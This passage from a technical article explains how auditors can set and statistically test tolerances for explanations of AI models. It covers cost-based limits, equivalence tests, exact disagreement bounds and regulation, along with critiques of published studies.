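| Cost of a false clearance | First type | Second type | Stop every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290 | 400 | 900 |
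| 50 | 590 | 460 | 900 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 560 | 900 |
| 500 | 5,090 | 1,360 | 900 |

The second type is better than the first at any ratio above about 34, so reviewers who disagree on whether the ratio is 50 or 100 can still agree to use the second. At a ratio of 500, neither is good enough.

Guo and colleagues give a general version of this method. Every decision between two actions has a threshold, the probability at which the decision-maker would switch. Here the reviewer should stop a model if the probability of a defect is above $1/(1+C_{FC}/C_{FA})$, which is about 2% at a ratio of 50 and 0.2% at 500. If one explanation is at least as valuable as another at every threshold, it is at least as valuable whatever the costs. They also suggest using an explanation's lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1 as a cautious estimate. Over that full range the minimum is always zero, because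 at a threshold of 0 the reviewer can stop every model and lose nothing. A reviewer would have to restrict the range to thresholds that correspond to plausible costs.

The prior is also uncertain. If 20% of models are defective rather than 10%, the limit at a ratio of 50 falls from 16.2% to 7.2%, and if only 5% are defective, it rises to 34.2%. Records of past audits tend to understate the prior because they leave out defects that nobody found. The prior can also change in response to audits, since vendors who know what reviewers look at have less reason to fix anything else.

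### Rare catastrophes

A single prior and a single cost also hide large differences between defects. With several types of defect, each with its own prior, miss rate and cost, the condition for approval becomes

$$\sum_k \pi_k m_k C_k\leq(1-\pi)\,s\,C_{FA}$$

In the main example, the right-hand side is 0.81 if a false alarm costs 1. Suppose that one model in 10,000 also has a defect that would cost a million times as much as a false alarm. Even if the explanations caught every ordinary defect, they could miss at most 0.81% of these rare defects. If only one model in a million had the rare defect, they could miss 81%. Nobody can measure such small probabilities from a few hundred models, so the tolerance for catastrophic defects depends mostly on the probability the reviewer assumes.

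This is a serious objection to using the formula to justify approval in such cases. The formula can still show that an explanation is not good enough. A miss rate as low as 0.81% is hard to establish, because a reviewer would have to catch about 370 planted defects without a single miss to be 95% confident of it.

Instead of looking for a better explanation, reviewers can also reduce the harm from a false clearance. If a lender first uses a model for a tenth of its applicants, and monitoring would reveal the defect before the lender expands its use, the harm might be ten times smaller. A ratio of 500 would then fall to 50, and the limit on the miss rate would rise from 1.62% to 16.2%.

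Another option is to add a second check. Two checks that each miss 10% of defects would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent. Clearing a model only when neither check finds a defect would lower the share of sound models cleared from 90% to 81%, again assuming independence. The limit on the miss rate at a ratio of 500 would then be about 1.46%, and the pair would meet it. But two explanations of the same model often miss the same defects. If their misses overlap completely, the combined miss rate stays at 10%.

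### How medicine justifies its margins

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they have to decide how much two treatments may differ and still count as equivalent. The maker of a generic drug usually does not repeat the trials that showed the original worked. It gives both versions to volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches the blood. Regulators generally accept the generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two averages lies within 80% to 125%. (The upper limit is 1 divided by the lower one, so it does not matter which product comes first in the ratio.)

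The range reflects a judgement that, for most drugs, a difference of about 20% in blood levels is not important to patients. Where a small change in dose can cause harm or make a drug ineffective, European regulators have narrowed the range to about 90% to 111%. A difference that is acceptable for one drug can therefore be too large for another.

Non-inferiority trials test whether a new treatment is worse than an existing one by less than a set margin. Researchers often use them where giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In the approach the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes, researchers set the margin by making a cautious estimate of how much better the existing treatment is than a placebo, then deciding how much of that benefit doctors could accept losing. Suppose earlier trials show that a drug lowers the death rate by 6 percentage points compared with a placebo,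 with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 8. The cautious estimate is the lower end of that interval, 4 points. If the new drug has to keep at least half of that benefit, the margin is 2 points, and the trial has to rule out a death rate 2 or more points higher than with the existing drug.

An auditor can use the same two steps. In the main example, relying on an explanation that misses 16.2% of defects is no better than stopping every model. Perfect detection would save 810 compared with that policy, so to keep at least half of the saving, an explanation can miss at most 8.1% of defects. This is a more sensible tolerance than 16.2%, because an explanation that only just meets the break-even limit saves almost nothing. Medical researchers fix the margin before they see the results, and auditors can easily do the same.

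The medical numbers can't be applied to explanations. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so similar blood levels are a good reason to expect similar effects. Agreement between a surrogate and a model gives no comparable reason to expect the surrogate to reveal defects. Non-inferiority margins also rely on past placebo trials, so medical researchers can often look up a treatment's effect. Few experiments have compared how well auditors detect defects with and without explanations, so an auditor has to assume or measure the effect of an explanation.

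A non-inferiority trial can also make a poor drug look as effective as a good one if patients often forget to take their pills. Similarly, an audit can make a poor explanation look good if it includes few defective models, or only models with obvious defects. Planting defects that are known to be hard to find would show whether the audit could have detected a difference.

### Numerical standards in law and bank guidance

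The main European and US rules on explaining AI set no official tolerance for lenders to use. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Whoever uses the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not define "clear" or "meaningful" numerically or require a fidelity test.

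The companies that supply these systems have a separate duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent" for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. That accuracy is how well the system predicts the world, and the article does not require a figure for how closely an explanation matches the system.

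The two duties start at different times. The right to an explanation applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex postpones the transparency duty to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of EU product-safety law. It also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it is unclear how far people can use it before those rules apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and guidance. Future standards could be more specific than the act.

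The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US banking agencies, replaced their 2011 guidance. It mentions interpretability measures as one way to assess whether a model's design is sound, but sets no minimum score for them. It refers to performance thresholds that each bank sets for itself, and calls for closer checks on models that matter more to the bank's business. This is compatible with setting a tolerance from the costs of error, although the guidance does not describe such a calculation.

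The guidance also covers models bought from vendors. Banks are expected to understand the design and performance of these models, even though they may not receive the code or data. The guidance "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover a lender's reliance on a language model's stated reasons. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about banks' use of AI, including these kinds.

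## Testing whether an explanation is within tolerance

Once an auditor has set a tolerance, they usually have to judge from a sample of cases whether the explanation meets it. An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool because it starts from the assumption of no difference and measures the evidence against it. Suppose the vendor's tree wrongly approves 5% of applicants in the smaller group and makes no other mistakes. An auditor compares the tree with the model on 50 of these applicants. A standard test for paired decisions needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to show a difference at the 5% level. A sample of 50 contains that many only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of audits, the auditor finds "no significant difference", although the tree overstates the group's approval rate by 5 points.

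Smaller samples make this result more likely, so a vendor who wants to pass has a reason to test few cases. Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With a million applicants, the same test would detect a difference even if the tree wrongly approved only 0.01% of them, which would hardly affect the audit. An equivalence test avoids both problems by assuming that the difference is too large and passing the explanation only if the data contradict that assumption.

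### Two one-sided tests

The usual equivalence test for an average consists of two one-sided tests, often abbreviated to TOST. Let $\Delta$ be the tree's approval rate for the smaller group minus the model's, and let $\delta$ be the tolerance. The hypotheses are

$$H_0:\ |\Delta|\geq\delta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |\Delta|<\delta$$

The test has four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor fixes $\delta$ and the acceptable risk of wrongly passing the tree, usually 5%.
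2. From a random sample, the auditor estimates the difference, $\hat\Delta$, and its standard error, SE.
3. The auditor calculates two statistics:

$$T_-=\frac{\hat\Delta+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad T_+=\frac{\hat\Delta-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}$$

4. The tree passes if $T_-$ is above the critical value and $T_+$ is below minus the critical value, which is about 1.65 in a large sample.

A high $T_-$ is evidence that the true difference is above $-\delta$, and a low $T_+$ is evidence that it is below $\delta$. The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two p-values.

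The lending audit can tolerate an error of 4 points in the gap, so a tolerance of 2 points for each group's approval rate is enough. Suppose the vendor runs the model on 400 randomly chosen applicants from the smaller group. The tree approves six applicants the model rejects and rejects four the model approves. The estimated difference is 0.5 points and its standard error is 0.79, so $T_-$ is 3.16 and $T_+$ is −1.90. The tree passes, with a p-value of about 0.03.

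The auditor can reach the same decision by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. Here the interval runs from −0.8 to 1.8 points. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each one-sided test allows a 5% risk of error at one end.

If a sample of 100 contained one disagreement in each direction, the estimated difference would be zero, but the interval would extend about 2.4 points either way. The tree would therefore fail, even though an ordinary test would have found no difference.

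Comparing the model with the tree also makes better use of limited queries than measuring the model's approval rate alone. With the same 400 applicants, a 90% interval for the model's rate would extend about 3.8 points either way, compared with 1.3 for the difference between the tree's rate and the model's. Running the tree on thousands more applicants takes very little compute, so the auditor can measure the tree's rate precisely and use the 400 queries only to estimate how far it is from the model's.

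### Cases and training runs

The calculation above treats each applicant as an independent observation, which is right for a claim about one tree and one model. A vendor who retrains the model every month might claim more broadly that its procedure always produces trees within tolerance. The independent unit is then a complete run of training the model and fitting the tree, so ten thousand applications scored by one tree count as one observation.

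Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, examine how much this matters. Their first example compares two ways of training an image model, judged by how well the model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. An earlier study had trained two models each way. The average AUCs differed by 0.0056, which is less than the margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043.

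More test images would have helped little, because the choice of images accounted for only about 14% of the estimated variance between runs. In simulations where runs varied a lot, Knopov and Shvai calculated intervals by resampling the images while treating the trained models as fixed. These intervals should have contained the true difference between training methods 95% of the time, but did so only about 53% of the time.

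To have an 80% chance of passing when the two methods are truly equal, the number of runs per method has to be at least roughly

$$n\geq\frac{2s^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. Here $s$ was 0.0080, so a margin of 0.01 requires 11 runs, or 12 after a correction for small samples. With two runs, the chance of passing was only about 3%, so the study could hardly have succeeded even if the methods were identical. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the requirement to 45 runs. If the methods really differ by 0.0056, showing that they are within 0.01 takes about 42.

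An analyst must estimate $s$ before using the formula, typically from a few pilot runs. Knopov and Shvai tested this approach on a public collection of 1,000 small networks that differed only in their random starting point. With five pilot runs per method, experiments designed to pass 80% of the time passed only 60% to 66% of the time, because most pilots underestimated the variation. Using a cautious upper estimate of the variation raised the pass rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

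Rare failures are harder to account for. If 5% of training runs go badly wrong, a sample of five runs will include no failure about 77% of the time. Those five runs may look so similar that the test passes a procedure whose average across all runs is outside the tolerance. Knopov and Shvai recommend inspecting individual runs for failures, but finding none in a short pilot does not rule them out.

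### Exact bounds on disagreement

When the tolerance is a disagreement rate, the auditor needs only an upper limit, since no surrogate can agree too often. If the surrogate and the model disagree on $k$ of $n$ randomly chosen cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate $u$ at which so few disagreements would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The surrogate passes if the bound $u$ is below the tolerance. The bound is called exact because it comes from the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, which works badly when disagreements are few. The table uses a tolerance of 2%.

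| Cases | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Within 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24 | 1.2% | 1.7% | Yes |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | No |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 2.2% | No |
| 750 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% | Yes |

The second sample has a lower observed rate than the first but fails, because 200 cases are too few. The third row has the lending vendor's figures. Even if the 10,000 past applications were a random sample of future ones, 98% agreement on them would not support a claim of at least 98% agreement in future.

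If none of the $n$ cases tested shows a disagreement, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is approximately $3/n$. The lending audit could tolerate only 0.4% disagreement when the auditor didn't know which group the disagreements fell in, so the auditor would need about 750 cases with no disagreements. If the smaller group made up 1% of applicants, the limit would be 0.04% and the auditor would need about 7,500.

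These are the smallest samples that allow a surrogate to pass, and good surrogates will often fail with them. A tree with a true disagreement rate of 0.2% of applicants, half the limit, would pass a 750-case test, which allows no disagreements, only 22% of the time. To give that tree an 80% chance of passing, the auditor should plan for about 4,900 cases and accept up to 12 disagreements.

The bound also requires independent cases. If a language model answers 100 questions 20 times each, disagreements may cluster on a few questions, so the auditor should treat each question, rather than each of the 2,000 answers, as one case.

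### Curves, subgroups and regions

A single rate is not enough if the lender might later change its cut-off for approval. The tree's approval rate could match the model's at a cut-off of 0.5 and be far off at 0.6. The auditor can instead plot the share of applicants above every possible cut-off and compare the two curves. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the curve from a random sample can be from the true one at any cut-off. With 95% confidence, the largest error is at most

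$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

For 2,000 applicants this is 3.0 points, so to support a tolerance of 4 points at every cut-off, the tree's curve must stay within 1 point of the model's sample curve throughout. Even if the curves match, the tree and the model may approve different people. Comparing only the area under the curves is an even weaker test, because two ROC curves can cross and have the same area.

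Tests on averages can also hide differences between subgroups. In the image experiment that Knopov and Shvai analysed, the difference of 0.0056 was an average over five sets of unfamiliar images. The second method did better by 0.028 on one set and worse by 0.012 on another, and both differences were outside the margin of 0.01.

Testing each group separately solves this, but with more tests, it becomes more likely that some group passes by luck. Suppose an auditor tests 20 groups to see which are within a 2% tolerance. At the usual 5% risk of wrongly passing a group, a group passes if it has no disagreements in 149 cases. But if all 20 groups were just outside the tolerance, about one would still pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of groups, which raises the requirement to 297 cases per group.

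The auditor needs no correction for multiple tests to make the single claim that all 20 groups are within tolerance, because the auditor would wrongly accept this claim only if a bad group passed by luck. For the same reason, the lending auditor can test both groups' approval rates at the 5% level. But the test is hard to pass because every group must pass. If the tree disagrees on only 0.1% of each group's cases, each group has an 86% chance of showing no disagreements in 149 cases, and the chance that all 20 groups do so is only 5%.

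Another question is how far from the original case a local explanation remains accurate. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar et al., 2024) presents a method that searches around the original case for the largest box in which the explanation's fidelity stays above a threshold. The method only needs to query the model. It samples points in a small box, and if all of them meet the threshold, it tries a larger one. If any point fails, it tries a box between the last one that passed and the failing point.

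If a box contains points that fall clearly below the threshold, $Q$ random queries miss them all with probability at most $e^{-QF}$, where $F$ is the share of the box that those points occupy. A flaw that affects half the range of each of 10 features occupies about a thousandth of the box, so about 3,100 queries would find it with 95% probability. With 20 features, finding such a flaw with the same probability would take about 3.1 million queries.

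Dhurandhar and colleagues reduce the number of queries by concentrating them near the points with the lowest fidelity so far. This helps if fidelity declines gradually towards the flaw, but much less if the flaw is a special rule that starts abruptly. The certified circuits of Hadad and colleagues leave no gaps between tested points, but certifying them requires access to the network itself.

| Method | What a pass can support | Blind spot |
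|---|---|---|
| Two one-sided tests on a mean | The average error is within tolerance | Errors that cancel out, and rare large errors |
| Exact bound on a rate | Disagreement is below the limit for cases drawn in the same way | Which cases disagree |
| Test on a whole curve | Approval rates are close at every cut-off | Whether the same people are approved |
| Subgroup tests with correction | Each group that passes is within tolerance | Groups that nobody listed |
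| Certified region | Fidelity is probably above the threshold throughout a box around one case | Small pockets inside the box, and everything outside it |

Outputs alone are not enough for any of these methods to support a claim that an explanation can be relied on. A surrogate used to select the best of many candidates also needs the audits that imitate that selection.

### Tolerances chosen after the results

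An analyst who sets the tolerance after seeing the results can make any explanation pass. In the image experiment, the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the same four runs would have shown equivalence with a tolerance of 0.05. Always setting the tolerance just wide enough to contain the interval raises the risk of wrongly passing a bad explanation from the nominal 5% to 100%.

Recent papers show less obvious versions of the problem. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that the study behind their image example chose its margin of 0.01 only when analysing the data. The margin at least had a practical basis, since a smaller improvement would not have justified the more complicated training method. The methods also failed the test, so choosing the margin late did not produce a false claim of equivalence.

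Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, asked 47 people to rate how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert answers. Eight of the models deviated from the experts by 77.6% to 80.5%. All 28 pairs of these eight models passed an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, and 24 pairs passed with a margin of 3 points.

Aledhari and colleagues describe the 5-point margin as pre-specified. But they justify it by comparing it with the 30-to-48-point gap between these eight models and the other two, which they could know only from their results. In one subject area the gap was only 19.2 points. They also grouped the eight models together because their scores were close, so the pairs were likely to pass.

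The reported results don't fit the test that the paper describes, which treats each model's answers as a separate sample. Given the variation between questions implied by the paper's figures, that test could pass only pairs less than about 0.7 points apart at the 3-point margin, or roughly a third of them. A paired test, which uses the difference on each question, would be more precise because the models' scores were correlated across questions, and it would pass about 24 pairs. An audit report should therefore state both the margin and whether the comparison was paired.

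*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) bases its margin on the noise in the experiment. Carmichael trained small models, called probes, to predict a language model's errors from its internal activity, and tested whether simple linear probes did as well as more complex ones. Across ten models, the two were equivalent within 0.03 on a correlation scale, a margin twice the largest variation Carmichael had found between the best few layers of a network. A margin set this way widens as the measurements get noisier, and it is unrelated to how much accuracy a monitor can safely lose. When Carmichael tuned the settings of the complex probes, they beat the linear ones by more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons.

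The best protection is for the auditor to record the tolerance, the sampling plan and the method of producing the explanation before anyone runs the model. The tolerance should be based on the consequences of a wrong decision. Publishing the interval with the verdict also helps, because readers can then apply their own tolerance.

### Equivalence tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) illustrates what can go wrong when the hypotheses are reversed. It tested six circuits, two that researchers had built into small networks by compiling a program and four that they had found in trained transformers. These four complete a repeated sequence, fill in the right name in a sentence, choose a year later than a given one, and predict the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

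The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model on the same input. If the two perform equally well, each should win about half the time. Writing $\Delta$ for the circuit's score minus the model's, the null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12\right|<0.1$$

This hypothesis holds if the circuit wins on 40% to 60% of inputs. The two compiled circuits passed, and the four from trained transformers failed.

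The caption of the results table contradicts this reading, since it says a tick means that the test rejected the null hypothesis. But the compiled circuits have ticks, and rejection would show that they were not equivalent to their models. The text describes these circuits as fitting the criteria well, so a tick must mean that the test did not reject the hypothesis.

Passing the test is weak evidence of equivalence because the null hypothesis is already that the circuit and the model are nearly equivalent. With only 20 inputs, a circuit could beat the model on 16 of them and still pass. The paper acknowledges that it did not study how often the test misses a real difference. A proper equivalence test would start from the opposite hypothesis, that either the circuit or the model wins at least 60% of the time. Rejecting that hypothesis would take about 70 inputs, even if each won exactly half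 the time.

The four failures are stronger evidence, but they don't show that the circuits are far from their models, because the test counts how often a circuit outscores its model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest would pass. A reviewer who cares about the size of the gap should apply the two one-sided tests to the average difference and put an exact bound on the share of inputs where the difference is large.

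The paper also compares each circuit with 100 random ones. This test sets up its hypotheses correctly, because a circuit passes only if there is evidence that it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, which at the 5% level means beating 96 of the 100. The circuits for names and years outperformed random circuits with up to 90% as many connections as the whole model, and the other two outperformed those with up to 30%. This is good evidence that the researchers did not find the circuits by chance, but it does not establish equivalence, since a circuit can beat every random one and still be a poor substitute for the model.

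Another of the paper's tests checks a circuit for unnecessary connections by assuming that each one matters and looking for evidence that it does not. The Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons requires that evidence to be stronger, so a circuit with many connections can pass more easily. In an equivalence test, the same correction makes passing harder. The circuits for names and years failed the paper's test despite this advantage, and the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and about 50% from the second with little effect on fidelity.

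### Outside auditors

The tests above require the auditor to have the model's output for suitable cases. Customers and campaign groups often have only the decisions and explanations that people happened to receive. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many of these decisions and explanations an outsider would have to collect to check whether the explanations match the model.

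In this analysis, a local explanation consists of a region around a case and a simple rule that should match the model there. An explanation is poor if its rule disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share $\gamma$ of the people in the region. The auditor sees $n$ random cases, with their decisions and explanations, and must estimate what share of all explanations are poor.

To check a rule, the auditor needs other cases from the same region, so the cost depends on the region's size. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of two limits on the auditor's error, one for the threshold $\gamma$ and one for the estimated share. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

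$$n\leq\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also describe a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$ when the regions are small. The two results nearly match when $\epsilon$ is small, so a region a tenth of the size takes about ten times as many cases to audit.

Suppose a loan explanation applies to a region containing one applicant in 10,000. A group that collected 10,000 decisions would expect to find one in that region. To show by an exact bound that the explanation disagrees with the model on less than 2% of the region, the group would need 149 cases there without a disagreement, and so about 1.5 million applicants in total. Pooling evidence from many regions can fail even if the group only wants to know what share of explanations are poor, because the proof constructs models for which a handful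 of cases in each region gives no information about that share.

Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the model treats the middle one differently. For any point on the outer sphere, either a linear explanation disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region, or the region covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of features. That is about one case in 20,000 for ten features and one in 1.2 billion for twenty.

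These results cover worst cases and a constructed example, so auditing real lending explanations may be easier. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that some methods can give explanations that outsiders can check when a table has few features. The theory does not cover SHAP, whose scores have no clear region. A global surrogate, such as the vendor's tree, applies to everyone, so a few thousand random decisions are enough to test it. But the vendor could also give each applicant a separate local explanation that outsiders could not realistically verify.

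Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that matching the model is only a minimum requirement. The misleading explanations in the bail study would have passed a check with a 3% tolerance.

They conclude that auditing complex models requires a third party with more access, but don't specify what kind of access. Being able to choose which cases to submit would probably help the auditor most. An auditor who could query the model on realistic applicants inside one region would need only the 149 cases, however small the region was. The vendor would have to state where each explanation is meant to apply, and the auditor would need enough data to generate plausible applicants there. Access to the model's parameters would allow proofs that cover a whole region, at least for small networks. The auditor would also need to confirm that the model answering the queries is the one making decisions about customers.
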